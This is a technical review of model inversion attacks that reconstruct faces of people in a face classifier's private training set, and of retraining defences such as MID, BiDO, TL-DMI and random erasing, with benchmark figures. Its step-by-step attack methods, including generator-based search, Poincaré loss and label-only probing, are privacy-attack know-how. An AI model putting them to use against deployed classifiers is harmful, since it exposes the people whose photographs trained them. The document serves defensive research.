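# Defending deep models against model inversion attacks: why defences are few and what retraining costs

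## What a model inversion attack recovers and how it works

A model inversion attack uses access to a trained machine-learning model to reconstruct representative examples of its private training data. In the standard example, a company trains a neural network to recognise faces, using photographs of a thousand people. Given a new photograph, the network returns a score for each of the thousand. The photographs stay on the company's servers, but the company ships the network inside a phone or lets people query it over the web. An attacker with access to the network picks one of the thousand identities and searches for an image that gets a very high score for that identity. If the search succeeds, the attacker has a recognisable portrait of a person whose photographs they have never seen. Researchers call the network under attack the target model and the chosen identity the target class.

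A face recovered by a model inversion attack is a likeness of the person and seldom a copy of a training photograph. *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), defines the attack broadly as a procedure that uses a trained model and some prior knowledge to recover training data or sensitive characteristics of it. The survey adds that attacks usually return representative examples and not the whole training set. *Plug & Play Attacks*, by Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), compares the attacker to a sketch artist who draws a face from what the model has learned. The paper's own attack generates whole heads with a background, whereas the training photographs are mostly tight crops of the face, so an exact reproduction was probably never possible. The images still harm privacy, because a person may be identifiable if the hair colour, wrinkles and distance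 between the eyes are right, whatever the style of the picture.

Several other attacks are easy to confuse with model inversion. Membership inference tests whether a record that the attacker already holds was part of the training set. Model extraction, or model stealing, copies a model's behaviour, often by training a substitute on the model's outputs, and does not try to recover the training data. Gradient inversion reconstructs inputs from the gradients that participants exchange when they train a model jointly.

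"Inversion" also covers reconstructing a particular input from the model's prediction on it. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, call this "data reconstruction", and use "training class inference" for recovering a typical face for each identity. The two attacks put different people at risk. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, points out that someone's query can leak even if the model never memorised it. The attack on the face classifier is training class inference, which exposes the people in the training set.

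### Levels of access

The attacker's search method depends on their access to the target model. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, distinguish three cases. With white-box access, the attacker has all of the model's parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can submit images and read the confidence scores the model returns. With label-only access, the model returns only the predicted class. Terminology varies slightly between papers. Zhou and colleagues count label-only access as black-box, and *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) calls black-box attacks that read scores "confidence-based".

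White-box access lets an attacker compute the gradient, which is how much a small change to the input would raise or lower the score. The attacker then knows which way to change the input at every step. Struppek and colleagues consider white-box access a realistic assumption, given how often models leak or fall into the hands of a dishonest cloud provider. But having the parameters does not guarantee a usable gradient. In the quantisation paper, a white-box attack called PLG-MI got no effective gradient from palm classifiers that store their numbers as 8-bit integers.

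Attackers nearly always use data of their own as well. Kahla and colleagues assume that the attacker knows what task the model performs and can therefore collect public images of the same general kind. For a face classifier, these can be any large set of faces from the web. The people in it need not appear in the private training set, and in the experiments below none of them do.

### Searching with a generator

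The earliest attacks targeted simple models. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Fredrikson and colleagues first attacked a linear regression that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, in 2014. They inferred a patient's genetic marker from the model's output and the patient's non-sensitive attributes by picking the marker's most probable value. In 2015 the group attacked decision trees and shallow face-recognition networks. A face image has too many pixels to try every combination of values, so they used gradient descent, adjusting the image's grey values in the direction that raised the network's score for the target person.

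That method fails on deep networks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, tested it against three deep face classifiers and found an attack accuracy of zero. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a separate evaluation classifier assigns to the right person. The target models did classify the reconstructions as the intended people, but the images were meaningless patterns. This can happen because most arrangements of pixels don't look like anything, and a deep network gives some of them very high scores.

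Their remedy was to stop searching among pixels and search among faces. The attacker first trains a generative adversarial network on public photographs. Such a network has two halves: a generator $G$, which turns a latent code $z$ (a list of numbers) into an image, and a discriminator $D$, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. Zhang and colleagues added a term to the training that pushes different codes towards images the target model can tell apart, since the search would have nothing to go on if they all looked alike to it. Then the attacker looks for the code that solves

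$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \; L_{\text{id}}(z) + \lambda L_{\text{prior}}(z), \qquad L_{\text{id}}(z) = -\log C(G(z)), \qquad L_{\text{prior}}(z) = -D(G(z)),$$

where $C(G(z))$ is the probability that the target model gives to the target class. The identity loss is small when the target model is confident that the face belongs to the target person. The prior loss is small when the discriminator takes the face for a real photograph, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. (The 2019 paper puts a weight of 100 on the identity loss instead, which comes to the same thing.) The gradient runs from the loss back through the target model and the generator to $z$. The attacker changes only the code and leaves both networks as they are. Zhang and colleagues started from five random codes, took 1,500 steps from each and kept the one with the lowest identity loss.

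The generator-based attack reached 46% accuracy against the strongest of the three face classifiers, which had been trained on 1,000 identities. The right person was among the evaluation classifier's top five predictions for 76% of reconstructions, compared with 1% for the pixel method. As a control, the researchers generated faces from the public data alone, without using the target model. These images looked realistic, but the evaluation classifier recognised none of them, so the identity information in the attack's reconstructions must have come from the target model. The paper also includes a theorem linking a model's vulnerability to its predictive power.

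Later attacks mostly refined the search. KEDMI, a 2021 method by Chen and colleagues, uses the target model's outputs to help train the generator, and recovers a distribution of codes for each person instead of the single code the 2019 attack found. Another 2021 method, by Wang and colleagues, treats the search as variational inference, a statistical technique for approximating an unknown distribution. In *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) argued that the identity loss all these methods shared was the wrong one. The probability for one person can rise because the image looks more like that person or because it looks less like everyone else, but only the first helps the attacker. They replaced the loss with the raw output for the target class (the logit), plus a term to stop the search from raising the logit without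 improving the likeness.

They also described a kind of overfitting. In a test on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, 26.7% of KEDMI's reconstructions scored well on the target model but badly on a second classifier, which suggests that they had fitted quirks of the target model rather than the face. To counter this, the attacker trains extra models on public images to imitate the target, and searches for a code that scores well on all of them together. With both changes, attack accuracy on the standard CelebA benchmark passed 90% for the first time.

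### The Plug-and-Play Attack

Many recent papers on defence use the Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA) of Struppek and colleagues as a benchmark. Earlier attacks worked at low resolution, and many tied the generator to one target model, so each new target required new training. PPA uses an existing pre-trained generator. For faces this is StyleGAN2, trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a public collection of 70,000 portraits, and the same generator can be used against any face classifier. StyleGAN2 first converts a random code into an intermediate code in which features such as hair and age are less entangled, and PPA searches over these intermediate codes.

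The attacker first draws 2,000 random codes, or 5,000 for the larger set of people in CelebA, and turns each into a face. The attacker then crops and resizes the faces to suit the target model, and records how strongly the model associates each face and its mirror image with the target person. The attacker keeps the 200 codes with the strongest associations for the next stage.

Optimisation comes next, for 50 steps per batch against models for FaceScrub (a dataset of actors) and 70 against those for CelebA. At every step the attack crops the current face slightly at random before showing it to the target model, so a code has to do well across many views of the same face. That makes it harder for a fooling pattern to survive. PPA also changes the identity loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the target class's logit is $y_c - 1$, where $y_c$ is the current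 score. Once the score reaches 0.99 the gradient is down to $-0.01$ and the face hardly changes any more, however wrong it still is. PPA measures instead a distance from hyperbolic geometry, the Poincaré distance,

$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert_2^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert_2^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert_2^2)}\right),$$

between the model's normalised logits $u$ and the ideal answer $v$, a vector with 0.9999 in the target position and zeros elsewhere. (An exact 1 would put a zero in the denominator.) Because the denominator shrinks as the vectors approach length one, the loss stays steep at high scores and the search keeps moving.

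By the end, nearly all 200 faces score close to 1.0, including the bad ones. In the final selection, the attacker cuts 100 random patches from each face, each covering between half and nine tenths of the picture, averages the target model's scores over them, and keeps the 50 faces with the highest averages. Struppek and colleagues reasoned that a face with the right features would keep its score when cropped. In their examples, the scores of some misleading images fell from almost 1.0 to almost 0.

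Removing one component at a time showed how much each contributes. Against one network trained on FaceScrub, the full attack reached 93.95% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 76.02% when cross-entropy replaced the Poincaré loss, and to 80.46% without the final selection. Skipping the initial selection lowered it by less than four points. Putting a discriminator back in lowered accuracy to 79.43%, which fits the authors' suspicion that a discriminator pulls the faces towards the style of the public photographs. PPA therefore has no discriminator-based prior loss and relies on the generator alone for realism.

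In a direct comparison on a smaller FaceScrub network, with FFHQ as the public data for every method, PPA reached 88.46% accuracy, Wang and colleagues' attack 61.63%, the 2019 attack 13.11% and KEDMI 5.72%. The last two scored low partly because their generators were built for images of 64 by 64 pixels, and Struppek and colleagues had to enlarge them for the test. PPA needed about five minutes on one graphics processor to produce 200 faces. It still depends on a generator that can produce the right kind of face. When the generator was trained on 1,336 faces from works of art, accuracy against a CelebA model dropped from 82.96% to 37.14%.

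*Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) followed PPA step by step against an undefended model. As the target model's confidence gradually rose, the reconstruction got closer to the nearest real photograph of the person. Several defences work by breaking this link between confidence and resemblance.

Newer attacks build on the same scheme. IF-GMI (2024) adjusts the generator's internal features layer by layer, as well as its input code. PPDG-MI (2024) fine-tunes the generator on the most convincing reconstructions, so that its images move closer to the private faces. AlignMI (2025) averages the gradient over several variants of the current image, which filters out directions that lead away from realistic faces. The gains over PPA vary. In *Confidently Wrong*, PPDG-MI raised attack accuracy against an undefended FaceScrub model from 85.93% to 87.27% on one architecture and from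 90.06% to 95.73% on another. PPA is still in regular use. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) runs it alongside IF-GMI, with the FFHQ generator and 100 target classes.

### Attacks without the parameters

An attacker who sees only the target model's scores has no gradient to follow, but can train a second network to reconstruct inputs from those scores. Yang and colleagues fed public face images to the target model, recorded the score vectors, and trained an inversion network to turn each vector back into the face that produced it. Once trained, the network reconstructs a face in a single pass.

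Many services release only the few highest scores, and an inversion network trained on complete vectors fails on incomplete ones. Yang and colleagues therefore truncated the scores during training too. Keeping the top two of (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) leaves (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0). When only one class is kept, the attacker can feed in a vector with a 1 for the target person and zeros for everybody else, and the network produces a representative face for that person. The fewer scores the vector keeps, the more generic the face becomes. In one example, the network reconstructed a person photographed from the side as facing forward when given only the top 10 or 50 of 530 scores, but as facing sideways when given the top 100. The public data used for training also matter. An inversion network trained on CelebA faces recovered people from a FaceScrub classifier, while one trained on pictures of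 aeroplanes, frogs and trucks did poorly.

These networks were tested on greyscale images and fairly shallow classifiers, and Fang and colleagues judge that they fail on deep ones. Later black-box attacks used a generator again and replaced the gradient with other ways of guiding the search. Some evolve latent codes with a genetic algorithm, using the target model's score as the fitness measure, and another uses reinforcement learning. SMILE, among the most recent attacks in Fang and colleagues' survey, first trains a substitute for the target model and then searches without gradients, mainly to reduce the number of queries.

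Label-only access looks much safer, since the attacker learns nothing about how close a guess came. Kahla and colleagues showed that changes of label carry enough information. Their attack, BREP-MI, rests on the idea that the most typical face of a person lies deep inside the region of codes that the model labels as that person, far from any boundary. The attacker draws random codes until one gets the target label. Around that code $z$ the attacker places 32 probes on a sphere of radius $R$, turns each into a face, asks the model for its label, and computes

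$$\hat g(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Phi(z+Ru_n)\,u_n,$$

where $u_n$ is the direction of probe $n$, and $\Phi$ is 0 for a probe with the right label and $-1$ for any other. Probes with the wrong label thus push the code away from themselves. If the new code falls outside the region, the attacker undoes the step and draws fresh probes. When all 32 come back with the right label, the radius grows by 30% and the process repeats, until no larger sphere will fit.

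Kahla and colleagues proved that, for linear models, this estimate aligns with the true gradient as the radius grows. For deep networks, a very large radius makes the estimate worse again, and their measurements show both effects. On CelebA, attack accuracy was 23% at the starting radius and just over 80% among the identities that reached a radius of 12.55, then declined for the few that went further. Recovering one person took between 10,000 and 16,000 queries, so a provider could slow the attack or make it easier to notice by limiting queries.

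The same paper compares the levels of access on one type of target network. LB-MI is the inversion network of Yang and colleagues, and GMI is the 2019 attack. The last three columns give attack accuracy for three private face datasets.

| Attack | Access | CelebA | PubFig83 | FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | white-box | 32.00% | 24.00% | 19.00% |
| KEDMI | white-box | 82.00% | 62.00% | 48.00% |
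| LB-MI | black-box | 1.67% | 2.00% | 0.50% |
| BREP-MI | label-only | 75.67% | 66.00% | 35.68% |

A black-box attacker can always do at least as well as a label-only one, because anyone who can see the scores can read off the label. Kahla and colleagues attribute the gap to how the attacks use public data, since LB-MI, unlike the other three, has no generator to keep its output realistic.

In *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022) achieve the same result with a different method. They use the target model's error rate to estimate how far a set of records typically lies from the decision boundary, convert that distance into synthetic score vectors, and train an inversion network on those vectors.

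### How researchers score an attack

Attack accuracy depends on the evaluation classifier, which stands in for a human judge. Researchers train it on the same private photographs as the target model but give it a different architecture, so that an image that merely exploits a quirk of the target will not count as a success. The classifier also has to be accurate. Those used by Struppek and colleagues scored 96.20% on held-out FaceScrub photographs and 93.28% on CelebA. Papers report attack accuracy for the classifier's top guess and often for its top five, and there is some dispute about how well either figure reflects real leakage.

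Researchers usually also report feature distance. The evaluation classifier's second-to-last layer represents each image as a list of numbers, and researchers measure how far the reconstruction's numbers are from those of the real person. A larger distance means a less faithful face. In their 2019 paper, Zhang and colleagues measured the distance to the average of the person's photographs and to the nearest single one. Struppek and colleagues used the nearest photograph, and repeated the measurement with FaceNet, an independent face-recognition network. For a FaceScrub model, PPA's average FaceNet distance was 0.72, compared with 0.63 between photographs of the same person. This comparison makes the attack look somewhat better than it is, because the first figure uses the distance to the nearest photograph, while the second averages over all of them.

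Nearly every study uses the same two face datasets, FaceScrub and CelebA. FaceScrub covers 530 actors and actresses. Its creators distributed links to 106,863 images rather than the images themselves, and many of the links no longer work. Yang and colleagues could download 48,579 images, and Struppek and colleagues only 37,878. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Studies usually train the target model on about 30,000 images of 1,000 of these celebrities.

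The source of the attacker's public images varies too. In older experiments, the generator was trained on the remaining celebrities in the same dataset, whose photographs match the private ones in style. Newer experiments tend to use FFHQ, which is a harder and more realistic test. When Kahla and colleagues switched the public images from CelebA to FFHQ but kept CelebA as the private dataset, the accuracy of BREP-MI fell from 75.67% to 46.00%.

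## Training the model to retain less about its inputs

A face classifier that distinguishes a thousand people needs some information about how each of them looks, but far less than a photograph contains. Some researchers argue that model inversion attacks exploit the excess information, and that training should therefore remove it. Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, try to limit "the redundant information about the model input contained in the prediction". Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization*, intervene earlier in the network, targeting the excess information that passes from the image into the hidden layers. The survey by Zhou and colleagues, which Peng co-wrote, generalises the idea to penalising the dependence between private inputs and the representations a model learns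 from them.

These defences are all retraining-based, so the defender must train or fine-tune the target model again under a changed procedure. The advantage is that the protection is in the parameters themselves, so it remains if an attacker obtains them.

If training removed all connection between the predictions and the images, an attacker could learn nothing from the predictions, but the classifier would be useless. Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the 2021 variational attack) therefore looked for the best compromise between privacy and accuracy. They also wanted the defence to hide what images with a given label look like in general, not just the training photographs, because a new picture of the same person reveals just as much about them.

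The goal of this defence can be defined with a game. A server trains a classifier, then draws a new record from the same population. The attacker gets the classifier, the record's label and any non-sensitive part of the record, and tries to guess some property of the rest, such as the person's hair colour. The attacker's advantage is how much more often they guess right than they would if the sensitive part were unrelated to everything else.

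### Penalising dependence on the input

Wang and colleagues call their method MID, for mutual information regularisation based defence. The mutual information $I(X;\hat Y)$ between an image $X$ and the model's prediction $\hat Y$ measures how much one narrows down the other. MID adds it to the ordinary training loss $\mathcal L$, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much privacy counts against accuracy:

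$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(y, f(x))\big] + \lambda\, I(X;\hat Y), \qquad I(X;\hat Y) = H(\hat Y) - H(\hat Y \mid X).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An ordinary classifier always returns the same scores for the same image, so $H(\hat Y \mid X)$ is zero and the penalty acts on $H(\hat Y)$ alone. The penalty makes predictions less varied, so different images get the same or nearly the same scores. If the network has built-in randomness, the penalty also makes the scores for a single image fluctuate more. Both effects make it harder to work back from a prediction to an image.

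The exact mutual information is impractical to compute for a deep network, since that would mean integrating over all possible images and predictions. Wang and colleagues move the penalty to a hidden layer instead. Call that layer's output $Z$. Whatever the prediction carries about the image has to pass through $Z$, so $I(X;\hat Y)$ can't be larger than $I(X;Z)$, and reducing the second puts a ceiling on the first. The training objective becomes

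$$\min_\theta \; -I(Z;Y) + \lambda\, I(Z;X),$$

where $Y$ is the true label. This is known as the information bottleneck. To approximate it, the layer produces a mean and a variance instead of fixed numbers, and the network draws $Z$ at random from the corresponding normal distribution. The loss then includes a charge for how far this distribution lies from a fixed reference distribution. An encoding that pins down the image precisely costs more than a vague one. The paper also adapts the penalty to simpler models. In a decision tree, for example, it changes the score that decides which feature to split on next.

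Peng and colleagues objected that such a penalty conflicts with the purpose of training, because a classifier is only accurate if its predictions depend on the image, and the penalty discourages that dependence. They showed the conflict on a face classifier, using constrained covariance, a measure of dependence that is easier to compute than mutual information. When they raised the penalty's weight from 5 to 20, test accuracy fell from about 85% to about 0.15%. The experiment is a better test of the principle than of MID, because MID's bottleneck has a term for keeping information about the label.

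Their own method, BiDO, treats the two sides separately. For a network with hidden layers $Z_1, \dots, Z_M$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{BiDO}} = \mathcal L + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \big[\lambda_x\, d(X, Z_j) - \lambda_y\, d(Z_j, Y)\big],$$

where $d$ is a measure of dependence. The term with $\lambda_x$ discourages the hidden layers from carrying information about the image, and the term with $\lambda_y$ rewards them for carrying information about the label. The defender has to tune the two weights together.

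The more effective version of BiDO uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) as its measure. HSIC passes each of two variables through a nonlinear transformation, $\phi$ or $\psi$, and takes the squared size of the covariance between the results:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\phi(X)\psi(Z)^\top] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(X)]\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(Z)]^\top \big\rVert_{HS}^2 .$$

With a suitable choice of transformations, it is zero exactly when $X$ and $Z$ are independent. In practice nobody has to write the transformations down. For a batch of $N$ images, the defender fills one table, $K$, with the similarity of every pair of images and another, $L$, with the similarity of their hidden representations. The estimate is then

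$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(X,Z) = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{N}\mathbf 1 \mathbf 1^\top,$$

where the matrix $H$ subtracts the averages. The value is high when pictures that resemble each other also have similar hidden representations. BiDO recalculates it for every batch and every chosen layer during training.

Peng and colleagues tested BiDO and MID against KEDMI on a CelebA classifier. BiDO with HSIC lowered attack accuracy from 75.93% to 46.53%, while test accuracy fell from 86.21% to 80.35%. MID, at the mildest of three settings, lowered attack accuracy only to 69.60%, yet test accuracy fell further, to 78.70%. On a classifier for handwritten digits, BiDO cut attack accuracy from 42.52% to 4.36%, and test accuracy fell by only a third of a percentage point.

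BiDO did less well against the variational attack, which searches with a StyleGAN generator. It lowered attack accuracy from 36.90% to 30.25%, but test accuracy fell by eight points. The standard deviations in that test exceed 20 points, so the difference in attack accuracy may not mean much.

One result in the paper fits the theory badly. Peng and colleagues removed the parts of the loss one at a time, again under KEDMI. With the input penalty alone, the network learned nothing and classified 0.83% of test images correctly. With the label term alone, attack accuracy fell from 62.73% to 27.47%, although the loss no longer penalised dependence on the image. Test accuracy also fell, from 85.31% to 64.73%, which they attributed to overfitting. The two terms together gave an attack accuracy of 31.40% and a test accuracy of 76.36%. In this test, adding the input penalty to the label term mainly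 restored test accuracy and did not lower the attack's success any further.

### Freezing the early layers

Another way to limit what a model retains is to train only part of the network on the private images. Developers usually build a large image classifier by taking a network already trained on a big public dataset and fine-tuning it on their own pictures. Ho, Koh and colleagues proposed a defence called TL-DMI in *Model Inversion Robustness* (2024), in which the defender freezes the early layers during fine-tuning and updates only the later ones.

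The frozen layers keep their values from the public network, so they can't hold any information about the private photographs. Training uses the ordinary classification loss, and the defender mainly chooses how many layers to freeze. The proportion of parameters left trainable varies a lot among the paper's networks. Fine-tuning still updates 13.9 million of VGG16's 16.8 million parameters, but only 17.8 million of IR152's 62.6 million.

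Ho and colleagues justify freezing the early layers with Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a result is to each parameter. They compute it as the average squared gradient of a loss with respect to that parameter. For the attacker's task, the loss was the distance between the reconstruction and the private images. After the first few of KEDMI's 3,000 steps, the early layers mattered most, including under other distance measures. Classification relies more on the last layers, so freezing the early ones should hurt the attacker more than the model's users.

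Fisher information only shows which parameters matter to an attack on a finished model, so Ho and colleagues also tested directly what happens when the first layers are fine-tuned on the private data instead of the middle ones. Attack accuracy went up, even though the first layers have fewer parameters. This is better evidence than the Fisher analysis because the test changes which layers are trained on private data and measures the result. It also shows that the number of parameters exposed to private data can't be the whole explanation.

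The paper compares the three defences on ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, under PPA:

| Defence | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.22% | 90.08% |
| BiDO | 91.33% | 76.65% |
| MID | 88.27% | 48.81% |
| TL-DMI | 91.12% | 21.32% |

As of 2024, TL-DMI had nearly the same test accuracy as BiDO but allowed less than a third as many successful reconstructions. It lowered attack accuracy by about 22 points for every point of test accuracy lost, compared with 7 for MID and 5 for BiDO.

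TL-DMI's lead is smaller under other attacks. Against KEDMI on VGG16, BiDO reduced attack accuracy from 87.71% to 39.77% and TL-DMI reduced it to 51.64%, but TL-DMI kept three points more test accuracy. Against the label-only attack BREP-MI on the same network, MID had the lowest attack accuracy of the three defences, at 16.47%, but also the lowest test accuracy. The choice between them depends on how much test accuracy the defender can give up.

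A defence's strength can also be adjusted, so a single figure describes only one setting. In a separate series on ResNet-101, Ho and colleagues varied the weight of MID's penalty. When the weight rose from 0.01 to 0.05, test accuracy fell from 92.70% to 90.85% and PPA's attack accuracy fell from 75.84% to 52.09%.

TL-DMI's results depend on the public dataset as well as the number of frozen layers. Ho and colleagues trained VGG16 networks on three public datasets before fine-tuning them on CelebA. When they left only 2.1 million parameters trainable, a network that started from FaceScrub reached a test accuracy of 81.48%, while one that started from ImageNet, which contains everyday objects and animals, reached 29.59%. Frozen layers that already extract facial features make the network better at recognising faces but also easier to attack. With 15 million trainable parameters, networks that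 started from ImageNet and from the face dataset PubFig83 had comparable test accuracy, but attack accuracy was about eight percentage points lower for the ImageNet one. Ho and colleagues advise choosing a public dataset that is not too similar to the private one.

The attacker's search can still reach high scores against a model trained with TL-DMI. Both the defended and the undefended VGG16 gave probabilities close to 1 to the faces KEDMI reconstructed from them. Yet attack accuracy fell from 90.87% to 51.67% with the defence, because the evaluation classifier did not recognise many of the high-scoring faces as the target person. Ho and colleagues call these faces false positives and attribute them to the lack of private low-level features in the frozen layers. The measurement doesn't establish this cause, since a model that had learned different features, without having less information,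 could also produce false positives.

### Changing the images or the last layer

MID, BiDO and TL-DMI change the loss or the layers that training updates. *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion* changes the training images instead. Random erasing, an old technique for making classifiers cope with partly hidden objects, blanks out a patch of each training image at a random position. The paper uses the same procedure for privacy, under the name MIDRE.

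The argument for MIDRE has two parts. A patch is always missing from the face during training, so the model never gets the complete face that an attacker wants to reconstruct. The patch also moves around, so the model can still learn to use every part of the face. According to the paper, the random position is crucial for the balance between privacy and accuracy.

The paper attributes the protection to changes in the model's internal features. After training with erased images, the features of reconstructed faces differ markedly from those of the private photographs. The features of each person's private photographs remain well separated from those of other people's, so the model can still classify them. In some of the paper's 37 experimental setups, attack accuracy fell significantly with no loss of test accuracy.

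Low-rank feature filtering changes the last layer of a classifier, which multiplies a list of features $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get the scores. The defender replaces $W$ with a product of two smaller matrices, $AB$. The matrix $B$ reduces the features to $r$ numbers, and $A$ computes all the scores from those. If $r$ is small, most of the variation in $h$ can't affect the prediction.

The filter restricts the attacker's gradient in the same way. Let $g$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the scores. The gradient with respect to the features is then

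$$\nabla_h = B^\top A^\top g,$$

which always lies in the space spanned by the $r$ rows of $B$. However the attacker designs a loss on the scores, it can only guide the search along those $r$ directions. The legitimate user loses little as long as the same directions are enough to tell the people apart. When researchers apply MID to a ResNet, they usually put its bottleneck in this position too, just before the last layer. MID limits information there by adding noise, while the low-rank filter does it by removing dimensions.

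### Evidence against the explanation

The case for these defences is that they lower attack accuracy, and that they do so by removing information about the inputs. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) dispute the second claim in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*. They reasoned that if it were true, effective defences would lower the dependence between images and hidden layers, models that completely memorise their training data would be easy to invert, and models deprived of most of the data would be hard to invert. All three predictions failed when they tested them on high-resolution face classifiers.

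In the first experiment, Torp and colleagues trained FaceScrub classifiers with each defence and measured HSIC between the training images and the output of each of the network's four main blocks. They used the code from the BiDO paper for the measurement and then attacked the models with PPA. These are the results for ResNet-152, a much deeper network than ResNet-18:

| Defence | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | HSIC, block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
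|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 88.2% | 71.66 | 72.32 | 72.72 | 72.72 |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 71.52 | 72.57 | 72.84 | 61.98 |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 73.68 | 73.68 | 73.68 | 73.63 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 71.73 | 72.52 | 72.93 | 72.58 |
| BiDO, low-HSIC variant | 94.0% | 81.5% | 2.16 | 1.26 | 9.31 | 71.81 |

TL-DMI protects best of the defences in the table but barely changes HSIC. BiDO slightly raises HSIC in every block, even though its loss penalises it. The increase is larger on ResNet-18, where HSIC in the third block rose from 37.80 without a defence to 73.80 with BiDO, yet attack accuracy fell from 90.1% to 53.0%.

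Torp and colleagues then looked for settings at which BiDO would work as its designers intended. They removed the label term and reduced the weight on the input penalty from 0.05 to 0.001. This reduced HSIC to almost zero in the first three blocks, and test accuracy stayed high. However, the variant protected less well than standard BiDO, with an attack accuracy of 81.5% on ResNet-152 and 81.7% on ResNet-18. The researchers attacked only 75 of the 530 identities for the variant but all of them for standard BiDO, so the small difference on ResNet-152 may be due to the choice of identities. The gap of almost 29 points on ResNet-18 is too large to explain that way.

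The protection does not come from low HSIC, although results in the fourth block, the one nearest the output, could seem to support the information theory. The variant, which protects poorly, hardly changed HSIC there, while MID, which does protect, lowered it by about ten. But TL-DMI protects better than MID without lowering HSIC in any block by more than a fraction of a point. The variant also differs from standard BiDO in both its weaker input penalty and its lack of a label term. The missing label term may explain the poor protection, which would agree with Peng and colleagues' finding that the label term alone brought attack accuracy down.

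HSIC is also only one measure of dependence. Torp and colleagues note that BiDO directly optimises an estimate of HSIC, and that for some problems there are better ways to use HSIC. MID penalises mutual information, which is a different quantity, and a model could in principle have less of it without a lower HSIC. The experiment rules out only the specific explanation given for BiDO and the use of HSIC to measure how well a model resists inversion.

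The second experiment used models that had memorised their training data. Torp and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of the training photographs, so that each label covered an arbitrary mixture of people. A network can't find a general rule in such data, but a large one can still memorise the label of every picture. ResNet-152 reached 99.6% accuracy on its training set and 0.1% on new images.

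PPA then failed completely. Attack accuracy is meaningless when labels don't correspond to people, so the researchers measured the FaceNet distance between each reconstruction and the nearest training photograph with the same label. This distance was 1.249 for the model with shuffled labels and 0.768 for a normal one. ResNet-18 gave almost the same figures.

This shows that memorising photographs does not by itself make a model vulnerable to PPA. PPA looks for a face that is typical of a label, and a random mixture of people has no typical face. The result is weaker evidence about whether memorised photographs are safe, because PPA does not try to extract individual training images. It still matters for the dispute over defences because it separates memorising the data from learning what a person looks like, and only the second helps attacks like PPA.

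The third experiment went to the opposite extreme and withheld nearly all of the data. Torp and colleagues wanted to delete as many pixels as possible while keeping the classifier accurate. They placed a layer in front of the network that multiplies each pixel by an adjustable weight, and trained it in two stages. The first stage gave a rough estimate $\hat D_{ij}$ of how much the network used the pixel at position $(i,j)$. The second stage added the penalty

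$$\sum_{i,j} \frac{\lVert D_{ij} \rVert}{\lVert \hat D_{ij} \rVert},$$

where $D_{ij}$ holds the current weights for the pixel's three colour channels. Pixels with a low first estimate pay a high price for staying in, so their weights shrink, and the procedure drops any pixel whose weight falls below a threshold. The researchers then discarded this network, kept the list of surviving pixels, blanked out all the others in every training image and trained a new classifier on what was left.

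For ResNet-152, the mask removed 97.8% of the pixels, and the classifier still reached a test accuracy of 91.0%. PPA's attack accuracy against it was 59.2%. Less accurate models are usually harder to invert, so Torp and colleagues compared the masked model with an undefended one whose training they had stopped early, at a test accuracy of 91.7%. Attack accuracy against the undefended model was 63.4%, about four points higher than with the mask. TL-DMI, using complete images, held attack accuracy to 16.3% at the same level of test accuracy.

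The benefit was somewhat larger on ResNet-18, where the mask removed 97.2%. Attack accuracy was 54.6%, compared with 62.0% for the model with early stopping. The newer attack IF-GMI reached 86.0% against the masked ResNet-152 and 79.7% against the masked ResNet-18.

The result also bears on some mathematical privacy guarantees, which limit how precisely anyone could estimate the training data from a model if the estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average. The deleted pixels had no influence on the classifier, so no unbiased estimate of them exists, and by this standard they are perfectly protected. PPA gets round the guarantee because its estimates are biased by its generator, which uses general knowledge of faces to fill in whatever the classifier leaves open. One of the papers that proposed such limits had already acknowledged that requiring unbiased estimates amounts to forbidding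 outside information.

However, a small fraction of a photograph's pixels can hold a larger fraction of its information, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. In an image of 224 by 224, 2.2% is about 1,100 pixels. Spread evenly, they would make a thumbnail 33 pixels wide, from which people can often recognise a face. The mask also kept the pixels that were most useful for telling people apart. Torp and colleagues call the dependence minimal only "in one intuitive view". The experiment is convincing evidence that an attacker does not need the model to have received detailed images, but it doesn't show that the attack works when the model has little information about the person.

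A fixed mask that hides almost everything gives little protection, while MIDRE hides part of each image, in a different place each time, and protects well. This makes the success of random erasing harder to explain by the amount of information withheld. The moving patch presumably changes which features the network learns to rely on.

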